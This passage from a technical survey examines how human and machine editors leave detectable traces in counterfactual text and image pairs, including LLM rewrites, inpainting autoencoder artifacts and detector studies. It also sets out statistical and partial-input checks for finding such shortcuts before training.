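Language models can also make large changes when asked for minimal ones. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared hand-made edits of sexist and hateful posts with edits by ChatGPT and two smaller models, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice. ChatGPT changed "I do not like female engineering teachers" to "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers." On average, ChatGPT changed 11.6 tokens in the sexism data and 14.5 in the hate speech data, compared with 2.4 and 6.7 for people. Flan-T5 and Polyjuice changed fewer than three. ChatGPT's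 edits are therefore closer to the freshly written hypotheses than the word "edit" suggests, and can show more of the model's style.

### What an editor chooses to change

An editor with no recognisable style could still leave a trace by always making the same kind of change. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, used word lists to sort hand-made edits. In film reviews, 98% of the edits changed words that express emotion or evaluation. In sexist posts, 79% changed a word for gender, for example by changing "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport".

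Sen and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on different kinds of edit to test whether such edits caused the false alarms on harmless posts. On HateCheck, models trained on edits to gender or identity words raised the most false alarms for both sexism and hate speech. For hate speech, mixing these edits with other kinds reduced the false alarms without lowering the F1 score.

Part of the rise in false alarms comes from models flagging more text of every kind. On tweets mentioning gender, BERT trained with edits missed 33% of the sexist ones, while BERT trained on originals missed 64%. The one exception to the rise is the hate speech model on HateCheck. Its misses and false alarms both fell, which a change in how much it flags can't easily explain. It now correctly classifies sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Over half of the hate speech edits changed emotional words, so this model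 had seen many pairs in which changing such words changed the label. Both models seem to have learned from whatever the editors changed.

Joshi and He's model of editing shows why this happens. A feature the editor leaves unchanged loses its correlation with the label, even if it is relevant, while a feature the editor changes can stay correlated. If a changed feature averages *μ* in positive examples and −*μ* in negative ones, the ideal edit shifts it by −2*μ* in a positive example and by 2*μ* in a negative one, so the edited copies match their new class on average. A least-squares regression on the combined data gives weight only to features the editor changed.

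Training on edited copies can be worse than not editing if the editor leaves too much of the relevant information untouched. Joshi and He give every feature a variance of 1 within each class and make the irrelevant features as strong a signal as the relevant ones, with squared averages that add up to 1 in each group. Let *a* be the edited features' share of the relevant group's total. Error is the average squared difference from the predictions of a model that uses all the relevant features and no others, measured on test data where the irrelevant features carry no information. Training on unedited data gives an error of 1/6. Training on originals and edited copies gives (1 − *a*)/(2(1 + *a*)), which is zero if the editor changes everything relevant and rises to 1/3 if *a* is 0.2. Editing therefore helps only if *a* is more than one half. In Proposition 1, Joshi and He give a break-even point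 of about 0.77, but the assumptions they state lead to one half.

They looked for the same effect in the hand-edited inference pairs. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT, on 700 originals plus 700 edits of a single type. For comparison, they also trained it on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. The table shows percentage accuracy on test pairs of each type.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase changes | Number words | Negation | Deletions |
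|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase changes | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Models trained on word swaps or insertions improved on the type of edit they were trained on, but mostly did worse than the ordinary model on other types. The largest loss was 14 points, for the model trained on insertions and tested on negation. Training on phrase changes transferred better, probably because they cover a wide range of edits. The results fit the argument about neglected features, but they would also fit a model that had learned a trace, such as an association between added detail and a particular label, because either problem would make a model fail when the type of edit changed.

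The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Training on word swaps improved accuracy on every type of edit, including those the model hadn't seen. But only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, so the model could still learn from the originals about features the editors hadn't changed.

With the training set fixed at 1,400 examples, including more types of edit raised accuracy on MultiNLI, a broader inference dataset. More edits from the same workers didn't help in the same way. Edited pairs beat ordinary SNLI examples only while the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Joshi and He suggest that this is because the variety of edits grew more slowly than their number.

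This is a reason not to rely on one language model for every edit, but hiring people doesn't solve the problem. In the 2023 comparison by Sen and colleagues, both ChatGPT and the human editors tended to make sexist posts harmless by deleting gender words.

### Edits that depend on a guess

Sometimes an editor has to guess something about a text before changing it. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, analyse this for edits that keep the label. Their classifier should judge whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. An editor therefore rewrites each review as if the reviewer had felt the opposite, while keeping the rest of its content.

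In their example, nine reviewers in ten are straightforward, writing positively about products they like and negatively about products they dislike. The tenth is sarcastic, writing positively about products they dislike and neutrally about products they like. Half of all reviewers like the product. An editor who sees a positive review will assume that the reviewer is straightforward and satisfied, which is right 90% of the time, and will produce a negative version. But a sarcastic reviewer would have written a neutral review if they had liked the product, and an editor who always makes the likeliest guess never writes that version. Nothing in the training data then stops the classifier from treating a neutral tone as a sign that a review is unhelpful.

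Mouli and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises the example. Edits based on the most likely context never make a classifier ignore more than edits based on all possible contexts, and in general they make it ignore less. Their remedy is to give the editor a context to assume, either by drawing one at random according to its probability or by going through all the likely ones. They prove the theorem but report no experiments, so how often the problem matters in real data is unknown. Their definition covers human editors as well as models, but among hundreds of people some would probably notice the sarcasm, whereas one model with one prompt may assume the same context each time.

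### People and language models as editors

Sen and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison of human and machine edits. They trained classifiers on originals plus edits from each source and tested them on posts from other datasets. Human edits worked best for detecting hate speech, while a mixture of human and machine edits worked best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits were nearly as effective as the human ones, but those from Flan-T5 and Polyjuice did poorly.

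The machine edits often failed to change the label. Two of the researchers labelled 600 of them without seeing the originals and found that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits still had the original label. ChatGPT failed less often than average, on 14% of its sexism edits and 42% of its hate speech edits. The researchers had deliberately trained on the machine edits without checking them, assuming that each edit had reversed the label.

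Failed edits make any trace more harmful. Suppose a model rewrites a hateful post, the result is still hateful, and the builder labels it "not hateful". The two versions differ only in ways unrelated to hate, so a classifier can fit both labels only by memorising them or by using the trace. Failures in one direction offset those in the other if editing goes both ways and leaves the same trace in each, but when editing goes only one way, as in the sexism data, all the failures push the classifier towards the trace.

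ChatGPT may leave a trace in its hate speech edits. Sen and colleagues measured how much each text helped a trained model predict its assigned label. After accounting for the size and type of edit, they found that ChatGPT's hate speech edits were easier to learn than people's, which is odd if 42% of ChatGPT's had the wrong label. They suggest that the human edits were usefully ambiguous. Alternatively, ChatGPT may have used different wording when adding hate than when removing it, which would make even a wrong label predictable.

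Later models still don't reliably change labels. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 90 English speakers label edits by five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, with 45 edits for each combination of model, prompting method and dataset. Depending on the model and prompting method, the label had changed in 62% to 87% of news articles and 42% to 73% of film review sentences, but in all of the SNLI examples. The larger Llama-3 70B changed fewer labels than the 8B version on both news and film reviews, with either prompting method.

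Automatic checks are a poor substitute for these human judgements. Even the best judge model differed from people by an average of 23 percentage points. People accepted all of the SNLI edits, but BERT trained on SNLI accepted only about two-thirds of them. The most reliable judges were models that came from a different family than the editor and hadn't been trained on the dataset being edited.

Letting a classifier steer the editing is riskier still. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) has a language model revise its edit, with feedback, until a classifier's prediction changes. With Qwen3-32B as the editor and written feedback, the success rate on IMDb reviews was 98%, compared with 68% for a single simple prompt. For rewritten SNLI premises, it was 60%, compared with 45%. But an edit counts as a success if it changes BERT's prediction, so if BERT treats "nobody" as proof of a contradiction,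 inserting "nobody" will pass. The method may therefore select edits that contain the cues a dataset builder wants to avoid.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. The editor must change nothing else, not even awkward phrasing, and may declare an edit impossible. Claude Sonnet then judges each rewrite, Claude Opus gets one chance to correct a failure, and the researchers discard whatever fails again. This should reduce both wrong labels and unnecessary rewriting. But Sonnet judges one rewrite at a time, so it would miss a repeated phrase such as "swimming in a pool", which looks natural in a single rewrite even if it appears in 10,000 of them.

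Discarding edits can also unbalance the labels. In the 2023 study, Polyjuice produced usable edits for 59% of the harmless posts but only 50% of the hateful ones. ChatGPT sometimes refused to write hateful text, but it did so inconsistently, even when given the same prompt again, and in the end only 1.4% of the posts in each direction lacked an edit.

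## Choosing an image editor: traces inside and outside the edited region

When someone edits a sentence, the words they leave alone stay exactly the same, but many image generators alter the whole picture. Replacing a cow with grass, for example, also slightly changes every other pixel, including those in the sky and the fence. An image editor can therefore leave one trace inside the region it was meant to change and another outside it, and a classifier often finds the second trace more easily.

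### How inpainting changes the whole picture

Inpainting replaces a chosen part of a picture with new content. The user supplies the picture, a mask marking the part to replace, and usually a text description. Most current tools use latent diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the picture instead of its pixels. *Order within Chaos* sets out the usual procedure:

1. An encoder compresses the picture into a small grid of numbers, called the latent. Stable Diffusion 1.4 keeps 4 numbers for each block of 8 × 8 pixels, which originally had 192 colour values.
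2. The generator fills the masked part by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. At every step, the program overwrites the latent outside the mask with the original latent, adding as much noise as that step calls for. The new content therefore takes shape in the right surroundings.
3. A decoder turns the whole latent, inside and outside the mask, back into pixels.

After editing, the latent outside the mask matches the original, but the pixels there don't, because the decoder has rebuilt them from the compressed version. Compressing a picture and decoding it again without editing it is called an autoencoder round trip. Joining old and new latents can also leave a visible seam at the edge of the mask, because each number in the latent affects a patch of pixels.

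Some tools avoid changing the surroundings by pasting the new content back into the original picture. In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) call the results "spliced" images, and call images that keep the decoder's full output "fully regenerated". Adobe Firefly, which they used through Photoshop in early 2024, produced spliced images with a gradual border. With other generators, the result depends on the surrounding pipeline. *DiffusionPrint* (2026) notes that several inpainting methods paste the edit back, while others return the decoder's output. When Mareen and colleagues used the generator SDXL to add skis to a photograph, the fully regenerated version also had small visible changes in a person's teeth, sunglasses and beard.

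### Why decoding removes fine noise

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain the change outside the mask by treating a photograph *x* as the sum of the scene *s* and random noise *n* from the camera's sensor. The latent *z* is too small to store the noise. A decoder trained to minimise squared error does best by returning the average of all the photographs that could have produced that latent, written *x̃* = E[*x* | *z*]. If a grey wall has a true brightness of 100 and the noise moves each pixel a few units up or down, the average is 100 everywhere and the noise disappears.

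The power *S*(*ω*) measures how much a set of pictures varies at spatial frequency *ω*, where high frequencies correspond to fine detail. Let *F* be the Fourier transform, which splits a picture into frequencies, so that *S*ₓ(*ω*) = E|*F*[*x*](*ω*)|². If the decoder returns the exact average, then

*S*ₓ(*ω*) = *S*ₓ̃(*ω*) + E|*F*[*x*](*ω*) − *F*[*x̃*](*ω*)|².

The last term is the power of whatever the decoder failed to recover. It can't be negative, so *S*ₓ̃(*ω*) ≤ *S*ₓ(*ω*). Sensor noise makes up most of the power at high frequencies, so most of the loss occurs there. The latent's fixed size adds to this effect. Halving the scale of the detail quadruples the number of values needed to describe it, so in a simplified model of compression, the maximum share of power that can survive falls to a quarter with each halving.

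Real decoders are also trained to produce realistic texture, so they don't return exact averages and the inequality may not hold for them. The frequency spectra of inpainted pictures contain a grid of bright dots and lines that averaging alone would not produce, so the trace seems to come from a pattern the decoder adds as well as the noise it removes.

### What detectors of generated images respond to

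Nebioglu and colleagues tested how much this trace matters using 30,000 matched triplets made from photographs of faces, streets, indoor scenes and everyday subjects. Each triplet contains an original, a version inpainted with one of three latent-diffusion models, and a copy of the inpainted version with the original pixels restored outside the mask. All three went through the same JPEG compression, so file format couldn't reveal which versions were edited. About half of the masks covered less than 5% of the picture.

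The researchers then tested existing detectors of AI-generated images. Corvi2023, a detector trained on images generated entirely by latent diffusion, was 94% accurate at distinguishing originals from ordinary inpainted images. Its accuracy fell to 55% once the backgrounds had been restored, although the generated content was the same. Restoration also creates a boundary between decoded and original pixels, so the drop alone doesn't show what caused it. The researchers therefore varied the parts of the image separately and recorded how often Corvi2023 flagged each version as generated.

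| Version | Inside the mask | Outside the mask | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | Original | Original | 1% |
| Round trip only | Decoded original | Decoded original | 91% |
| Standard inpainting | Generated | Decoded original | 89% |
| Inpainting with original pixels put back inside the mask | Original | Decoded original | 88% |
| Inpainting with original background restored | Generated | Original | 11% |
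| RePaint, which generates pixels directly | Generated | Original | 10% |

The detector Corvi2023 flagged inpainted photographs only one percentage point less often when all the generated content was replaced with original pixels, but 78 points less often when the background was restored instead. Generated content does have some effect, since the detector flagged 11% of the pictures with restored backgrounds but only 1% of the originals. Other detectors relied to different degrees on the round trip through the autoencoder. DDA, which had been trained on round-trip copies, flagged 94% of photographs that had only made the round trip, while two others flagged 68% and 61%.

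The detector Corvi2023 was about 75% accurate when shown only the region inside the mask, whether or not the researchers had restored the background. Its accuracy was 20 points lower on the whole restored picture, so it missed evidence in the edited region that it could recognise in isolation.

The researchers also compared the frequency spectrum outside the mask at each stage. The round trip alone moved it 17.9 units from the original, and the full inpainting process moved it 18.4, so they attribute 97% of the shift to the round trip. The 97% is a ratio of two distances, which could be similar even if the shifts went in different directions. But a decoder would remove noise and add a grid pattern with or without an edit, so the attribution is plausible.

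A simple linear classifier that saw only the frequency spectrum of the background could also tell inpainted pictures from originals. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random inpainted picture above a random original, was 0.941, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Colour and texture gave lower AUCs of 0.612 and 0.658. Restoration made the backgrounds identical, so the spectrum's AUC fell to exactly 0.500. This confirms that the copying worked but doesn't test for traces elsewhere in the picture.

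These detectors were mostly built to recognise fully generated pictures. A latent-diffusion model passes all such pictures through its decoder, so it was reasonable for the detectors to learn the decoder's marks. Someone training a cow classifier wants the network to ignore those marks. The study doesn't include such a classifier, so it shows how easily networks can detect the trace, but not how often a classifier would use it when the picture also contains a cow.

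People noticed the changes outside the mask too, at least in faces. In a test with 153 participants, accuracy on inpainted pictures fell from 63.8% to 56.2% when the researchers restored the background. It fell from 70.6% to 55.1% for pictures from a collection of faces, but barely changed for indoor scenes. If someone edits the hair in a portrait, the round trip may therefore alter the face enough for a person to notice, which matters if the classifier is meant to judge expression or identity.

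### What remains when the background is original

Restoring the background removes all traces outside the mask, so any that remain must be inside the mask or at its edge. Nebioglu and colleagues measured what remained by training four networks to tell original pictures from edited ones. The table gives the networks' accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Trained and tested on standard inpainting | Trained on standard, tested on restored | Trained and tested on restored |
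|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 98.4 | 59.8 | 75.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.9 | 60.3 | 63.0 |
| EfficientNet | 95.2 | 56.7 | 67.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 97.3 | 55.7 | 71.2 |

The last column matters most for someone building pairs. Networks trained on pictures with restored backgrounds still correctly classified between 63% and 75% of them as edited or original, so restoration weakens the trace but doesn't remove it. The best network, CLIP, had an AUC of 0.890, which means it ranked an edited picture above an original 89% of the time. Its accuracy understates what it had learned, because accuracy also depends partly on the threshold for labelling a picture as edited.

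The effect of restoration on a dataset depends on the direction of editing. With one-way editing, any remaining trace predicts the label directly. With two-way editing, a network can predict the label by combining the trace with the background. If the background matches the label in 90% of the originals, the formula given earlier implies that a network that detected editing as well as CLIP did on standard inpainting could label 89% of the pictures correctly without using the target concept. With restored backgrounds, it could still label 70% correctly.

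The remaining clue may come from the generated content itself. An EfficientNet trained only on crops of the edited region was 88.7% accurate on other crops, though it might also use the join around the edit. Softening the join made little difference to detectors that had never seen restored pictures, but the researchers don't report the same test for networks trained on restored pictures. Pasting original pixels back can't remove a trace in the generated content, because the change to the target concept is in the same pixels.

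Training on a mixture of standard and restored pictures reduced reliance on the background but did not eliminate it. An EfficientNet trained on equal numbers of each was 88.8% accurate on standard pictures and 68.1% on restored ones, compared with 95.2% and 56.7% for one trained only on standard pictures. When restored pictures made up three-quarters of the training data, accuracy was 86.6% and 69.4%. On restored pictures from FLUX.1, an inpainter not used in the training data, the best mixture reached only 58.6%.

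The clearest evidence that edited pictures can teach a network to use the trace comes from B-Free, a detector designed to avoid such biases. Before further training, it was 81.1% accurate on restored pictures. Its accuracy fell to 62.8% after more training on standard inpainting, but was 83.6% when the extra training instead used equal numbers of standard and restored pictures. The network therefore got worse at finding local edits when all the edited pictures in the extra training had the trace outside the mask, and better when only half did.

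### How little a network needs in order to learn the round trip

A detector can become very accurate when the only difference between its two training classes is a round trip through an autoencoder. In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) passed 179,257 photographs through the autoencoder of an early latent-diffusion model. They then trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish the photographs from their reconstructed copies, using no fully generated images. The network correctly classified 94.9% to 100% of the images in each of six generated sets, and 99.9% of real images.

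Trained on only 1,000 photographs and their copies, the network found 83% of the generated pictures at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the real ones. A network trained on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 ordinary generated pictures found only 47%. When the two classes have the same content, there is little to learn except the trace. The same could happen with minimal pairs, where little changes apart from the target concept and the trace. A cow classifier could learn the concept instead, an option this detector didn't have, but it could still learn the trace from a few thousand pairs.

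A detector can also learn a decoder's traces from pictures that look nothing like photographs. Sundara Rajan and colleagues repeated the experiment with abstract patterns produced by short graphics programs. Their detector recognised at least 98% of the generated pictures in every group, although it also flagged 15% of real images as generated. Changing the subject of the training pictures is therefore unlikely to stop a network from learning the traces of the round trip.

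File handling also made these copies differ from the photographs. Some of the photographs had been saved as WebP files, and their copies lacked the WebP compression marks. The detector learned to associate those marks with real pictures, so it rated generated pictures as more likely to be real after heavy WebP compression. Size can cause a similar problem. In an earlier training set, every generated picture was 256 pixels square, while many of the photographs were larger and had to be shrunk. The detector learned to treat signs of shrinking as evidence that a picture was real. An image editor that returns every picture at one size or in one format could create the same kind of clue.

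File format can be a stronger cue than the traces left by the round trip. In a small reproduction of the method, Duan (2025, *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection*) trained a detector on JPEG-compressed photographs and uncompressed round-trip copies. The detector misclassified 73% of uncompressed photographs as generated and 79% of compressed generated pictures as real.

### Comparing inpainters and autoencoders

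A dataset builder might choose a newer inpainter to avoid the trace. Nebioglu and colleagues compared four inpainters. For each, they measured how much the background differed from the original and how accurately the detector Corvi2023 distinguished the inpainted images from originals.

| Inpainter | What it works on | Difference in background | Accuracy, standard output | Accuracy, background restored |
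|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent, 4 numbers per position | 2.41 | 95.1% | 54.9% |
| SDXL | Latent, 4 numbers per position | 2.18 | 91.7% | 56.6% |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Latent, 16 numbers per position | 1.63 | 88.2% | 57.1% |
| RePaint | Pixels | 0.00 | 54.8% | 54.8% |

The smaller the difference in the background, the lower the accuracy. The researchers report a correlation of 0.99, but from only four points, one of which is far from the others. FLUX.1 preserves more of the picture, as expected from its larger latent, but Corvi2023 still recognised its output well. RePaint leaves the background untouched because it never compresses the picture. However, it took about nine minutes to edit a 256 × 256 picture on an older graphics card, compared with less than 30 seconds for a latent model at higher resolution. It also usually needs a separate model for each dataset, and the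 researchers found the quality of its edits inconsistent.

An inpainter can leave a strong trace even when accuracy here is low. Corvi2023 was trained on an older latent-diffusion model, so it may miss traces from a different generator, even ones a new classifier could easily learn. Duan showed how much the training source can matter by training separate detectors on round-trip copies from three autoencoders. He tested each detector on 1,000 fully generated pictures from each generator. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures that each detector found.

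| Copies used for training | Stable Diffusion pictures | SDXL pictures | FLUX pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 97.3 | 16.8 | 35.3 |
| SDXL | 92.8 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| FLUX | 57.9 | 0.1 | 98.3 |

The detector trained on FLUX copies found almost every FLUX picture, so FLUX's autoencoder leaves a strong trace of its own. Sundara Rajan and colleagues' two detectors, trained on copies from the older autoencoder, had recognised only 10% and 26% of FLUX.1 pictures. Anyone relying on such a detector might wrongly conclude that FLUX leaves almost no trace, and then use FLUX edits to train a classifier, which could learn the trace.

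Duan concludes that detectors trained on one autoencoder struggle with pictures from another, but the detector trained on SDXL copies detected a larger share of Stable Diffusion pictures than of SDXL pictures. The study is small, and some results on this question conflict. Corvi2023 detected only 3% of fully generated FLUX.1 pictures in the test by Sundara Rajan and colleagues, but to reach 88.2% accuracy on FLUX.1 Fill edits, it must have flagged at least 76% of them. Different processing of the pictures may explain part of the gap. The safest way to find out whether an editor leaves a learnable trace is therefore to train a new detector on that editor's output.

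A generator that works on pixels can also lose fine detail if it has to reconstruct the picture before changing it. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* compares two ways of finding the noise from which a generator would produce a given photograph. DDIM inversion smooths away high-frequency detail. The other method stores extra information at each step and reproduces an unedited picture exactly, but the surroundings may still change when an edit is made. Many commercial editors redraw the whole picture without a mask. Nebioglu and colleagues could not test these editors because without a mask there is no defined background to restore.

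The choice of classifier also matters. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) trained only a linear layer on top of large, frozen vision models. The best of these detectors averaged 96% accuracy across eight generators, but the method performed poorly on round-trip copies and local edits. A builder who trains only a final layer may therefore face less risk from this trace. However, the training set contained fully generated images and no round-trip copies, so the frozen features may still carry information about the trace. *Rel-Zero* (2026) found that a round trip shifted a vision transformer's internal features much as real generative edits did. When Nebioglu and colleagues fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights, it recognised standard inpainting with 98.4% accuracy.

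### Edits steered by a classifier

A dataset builder can use a classifier to guide the image editor instead of describing the change in words. Visual counterfactual explainers alter an image step by step until the classifier's prediction changes. They were designed to reveal what a classifier relies on, such as hair colour or background. But as with classifier-guided text edits, the prediction may change even though the correct label does not, in this case because of a faint pattern that means nothing to a person.

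*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds a teacher, either a person or another model, to check each edit. The teacher gives the edited picture the new label if the target concept has changed, and keeps the old label if only something irrelevant has changed. The classifier being corrected then also trains on these pictures.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, use two tests to find edits that carry no meaning. One checks whether an edit that changes the student's answer also changes the answer of a copy trained to imitate the student from a different random start. A pattern that exploits an accident of one network's weights will often fail this test. The other is Gain, which measures whether the student improves after training on the edits:

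Gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before).

The researchers measure accuracy on data without the misleading correlation. If a student's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, its error rate halves, so its Gain is 50%.

One experiment used photographs of faces with a copyright tag added so that it correlated with smiling. Four explainers then edited pictures for a ResNet-18 trained on these photographs.

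| Explainer | Edits that changed the student's answer | Of these, edits that also changed the copy's answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 37.8 |
| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 8.3 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 69.6 |

DiME changed the student's answer almost nine times out of ten, but few of its edits affected the copy, and the student learned little from them. Counting only successful flips would favor DiME over ACE, even though ACE's edits were far more useful. SCE, the researchers' own method, did best. It follows a smoothed imitation of the student, which makes it less likely to exploit small irregularities in the student's decisions.

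An edit can pass the copy test without being meaningful, because some patterns affect every classifier trained on the same data. In a hair-colour task in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, SCE changed the predictions of both student and copy for 96.5% of pictures, but often with the masks and textures mentioned earlier, and its Gain was 23.4%. A newer method, DiDAE, changed both predictions for only 58.9% of pictures but had a Gain of 35.5%. This is only moderate evidence in favour of DiDAE, because SCE's figures come from a single run.

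A meaningless edit can still teach the student a shortcut, so the paper goes too far when it argues that such edits teach nothing and that Gain is therefore immune to this problem. If the editor adds one pattern when it makes people look blond and another when it makes them look dark-haired, each pattern can become associated with a particular label, and the student can learn that association. Gain is still a useful test because its test pictures are unedited, so learning these patterns would not help the student there.

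Gain also depends on much more than the edits. In the 2025 study, about 9% of DiME's attempts on a synthetic task with grey squares changed the answers of both the student and the copy, and DiME's Gain was 9.3%. In the 2026 study, which used a different set-up, the share was 8% but the Gain was 69.1%. A few meaningful edits may be enough when the task is simple. Gain also depends on the teacher. In most of these comparisons, the teacher was a classifier trained without the misleading correlation, and a builder would rarely have such a classifier. When people took its place and judged each type of edit from a set of examples, DiDAE's Gain was almost unchanged on the squares but fell from 32.7% to 20.9% on hair colour.

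## Checking the pairs before training

The finished pairs will probably contain some trace of the editor, whichever one the builder chooses. Before training, the builder can check how easy the trace is to detect and whether it predicts the label. It makes sense to search first for any difference between edited and unedited examples, then for particular cues.

### Telling edited examples from originals

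The broadest check is to train a new classifier to tell the edited copies from the originals. Both twins of a pair must go on the same side of the split between training and test data. If a random 80% of the examples go into training instead, about 80% of the test pictures will have a twin there with the opposite label. A classifier that memorises scenes and repeats the twin's label will get all of these wrong. It will guess right on about half of the rest, for an accuracy of about 10%. Few classifiers memorise that thoroughly, but even a mild version of the effect lowers the score and can hide a real editing trace.

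One-way editing needs a different comparison. If every original shows a cow and no edited copy does, the classifier can score 100% by finding cows, even if the editor left no trace. The builder should instead compare edited pictures without cows to natural pictures without cows. The natural pictures should have backgrounds similar to those in the edited ones, or the classifier may be separating grass from sand.

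With two-way editing, the builder can make this comparison within each label, then train a detector on removals and test it on insertions. If it does well on removals but badly on insertions, the two kinds of edit probably leave different marks, which can predict the label even though the edits go both ways.

High accuracy shows that a trace exists, but the design of the dataset determines whether that trace predicts the label. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, examined 17 benchmarks for vision-language models, which relate images to text. In some, the model must match a caption to a real photograph and reject a generated picture. The researchers note that the generated pictures are easy to tell from real ones, so a model can answer correctly without reading the caption. They recommend that the right and wrong answers be either all real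 or all generated.

### Hiding the part that should decide the label

A partial-input test shows more directly whether a trace predicts the label. As Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe it in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, the builder chooses a part of the input, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on what is left, and tests it.

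Which part of the input to keep depends on what the editor changed. The builder runs a premise-only test for rewritten premises and a hypothesis-only test for rewritten hypotheses. For edited captions, the builder hides the image. For edited images, the builder covers the object and keeps the background, using the same rectangle in both images of a pair because a mask shaped like the object would reveal what it is.

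The background-only test can also detect a rule that testing each cue separately would miss. In the two-way cow example, neither the grass nor the editing trace predicts the label alone, but together they predict it 90% of the time. If the editor returns a fully decoded picture, the background contains both cues, so a network trained on backgrounds can learn to combine them. Pasting the original background back removes the trace from the background, so this test can no longer detect the rule, although a trace may remain in the part of the picture the test hides.

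Testing an existing model with the image hidden is easier than training a new one, but it can miss regularities specific to the dataset. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes training on the dataset's own non-visual input with cross-validation. The builder divides the data into several parts and predicts the answers in each part with a model trained on the others. This produces an overall figure and a bias score for each question, showing which examples are easiest to guess. In a dataset of pairs, both twins again have to go in the same part.

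A near-chance score from a premise-only or hypothesis-only model doesn't show that the dataset is free of artifacts. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding code words to SNLI, one to each premise and one to each hypothesis. A in the premise with B in the hypothesis meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. They arranged the other code words in the same way, so that no single word predicted the label but every combination identified it. A model that reads only one of the sentences gains nothing from the code words, but a model that reads both can use them to score 100%.

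They found a weaker version of this problem in the original SNLI data. BERT labelled 70.1% of examples correctly from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% with the last noun of the premise added, which reduced its errors by 15%. In one example, the hypothesis was that a young boy was crying, and the added noun was "camera". The second model correctly predicted "contradiction", apparently because children who look at cameras in the training captions tend to be smiling. A person given only the word "camera" as the premise would have no reason to choose that label.

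### Testing words one at a time

If a partial-input test scores above chance, the builder will want to know which features are responsible. Gardner and colleagues use a standard test of proportions. Let *n* be the number of times a word occurs, *p̂* the share of those occurrences with a given label, and *p*₀ the share one would expect if the word said nothing about the label. Then

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

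Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and a word occurs in 200 reviews, 130 of them positive. Then *p̂* is 0.65, *p*₀ is 0.5 and the square root is 0.0354, so *z* is about 4.2. For a single word chosen in advance, this would be strong evidence, since chance would produce such a high value less than once in 50,000 tries.

But a builder who tests every word will get many high values by chance. At a 1% significance level, 28,000 uninformative words would produce about 280 false alarms for each label. Gardner and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of words tested. With 28,000 words, *z* must reach about 4.96, so the word in the example falls short. It would pass if 136 of the 200 reviews were positive, or if 65% of about 275 reviews were. It would also pass if the builder had listed only 100 suspicious words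 beforehand, because the threshold would then be about 3.7.

The formula treats every occurrence as independent, which wastes information when the data consists of pairs. A word that the editor leaves alone occurs once under each label. Suppose the 200 reviews include 60 pairs in which both twins contain the word. These pairs account for 60 positive and 60 negative reviews. In the other 80 reviews, only one twin has the word, and 70 of these are positive and 10 negative. Testing those 80 gives a *z* of 6.7, well above the corrected threshold. Counting only the words that differ between twins is therefore better for minimal pairs.

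The statistic combines how often a word occurs with how strongly it predicts the label. In the inference data described earlier, "Nobody" occurred 592 times in the crowd workers' hypotheses and "swimming" 16,281 times in GPT-4's, each in contradictions over 90% of the time. The *z* value is about 31 for "Nobody" and 159 for "swimming". Ranking by the share of contradictions alone would put "Nobody" slightly ahead. In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found significant links between the neutral label and ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which lean only slightly towards that label but are very common.

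Small datasets can pass this test because they have too few examples to reveal a bias. Suppose an editor starts from unbiased examples but rejects a fraction *r* of the negative ones that contain a certain word. In the model that Gardner and colleagues use, the share of that word's occurrences with a positive label becomes 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.1, the share is 52.6%, regardless of the dataset's size. We would expect the bias to exceed the corrected threshold only after about 8,900 occurrences of the word, so the test would miss the same bias in a dataset a tenth of that size.

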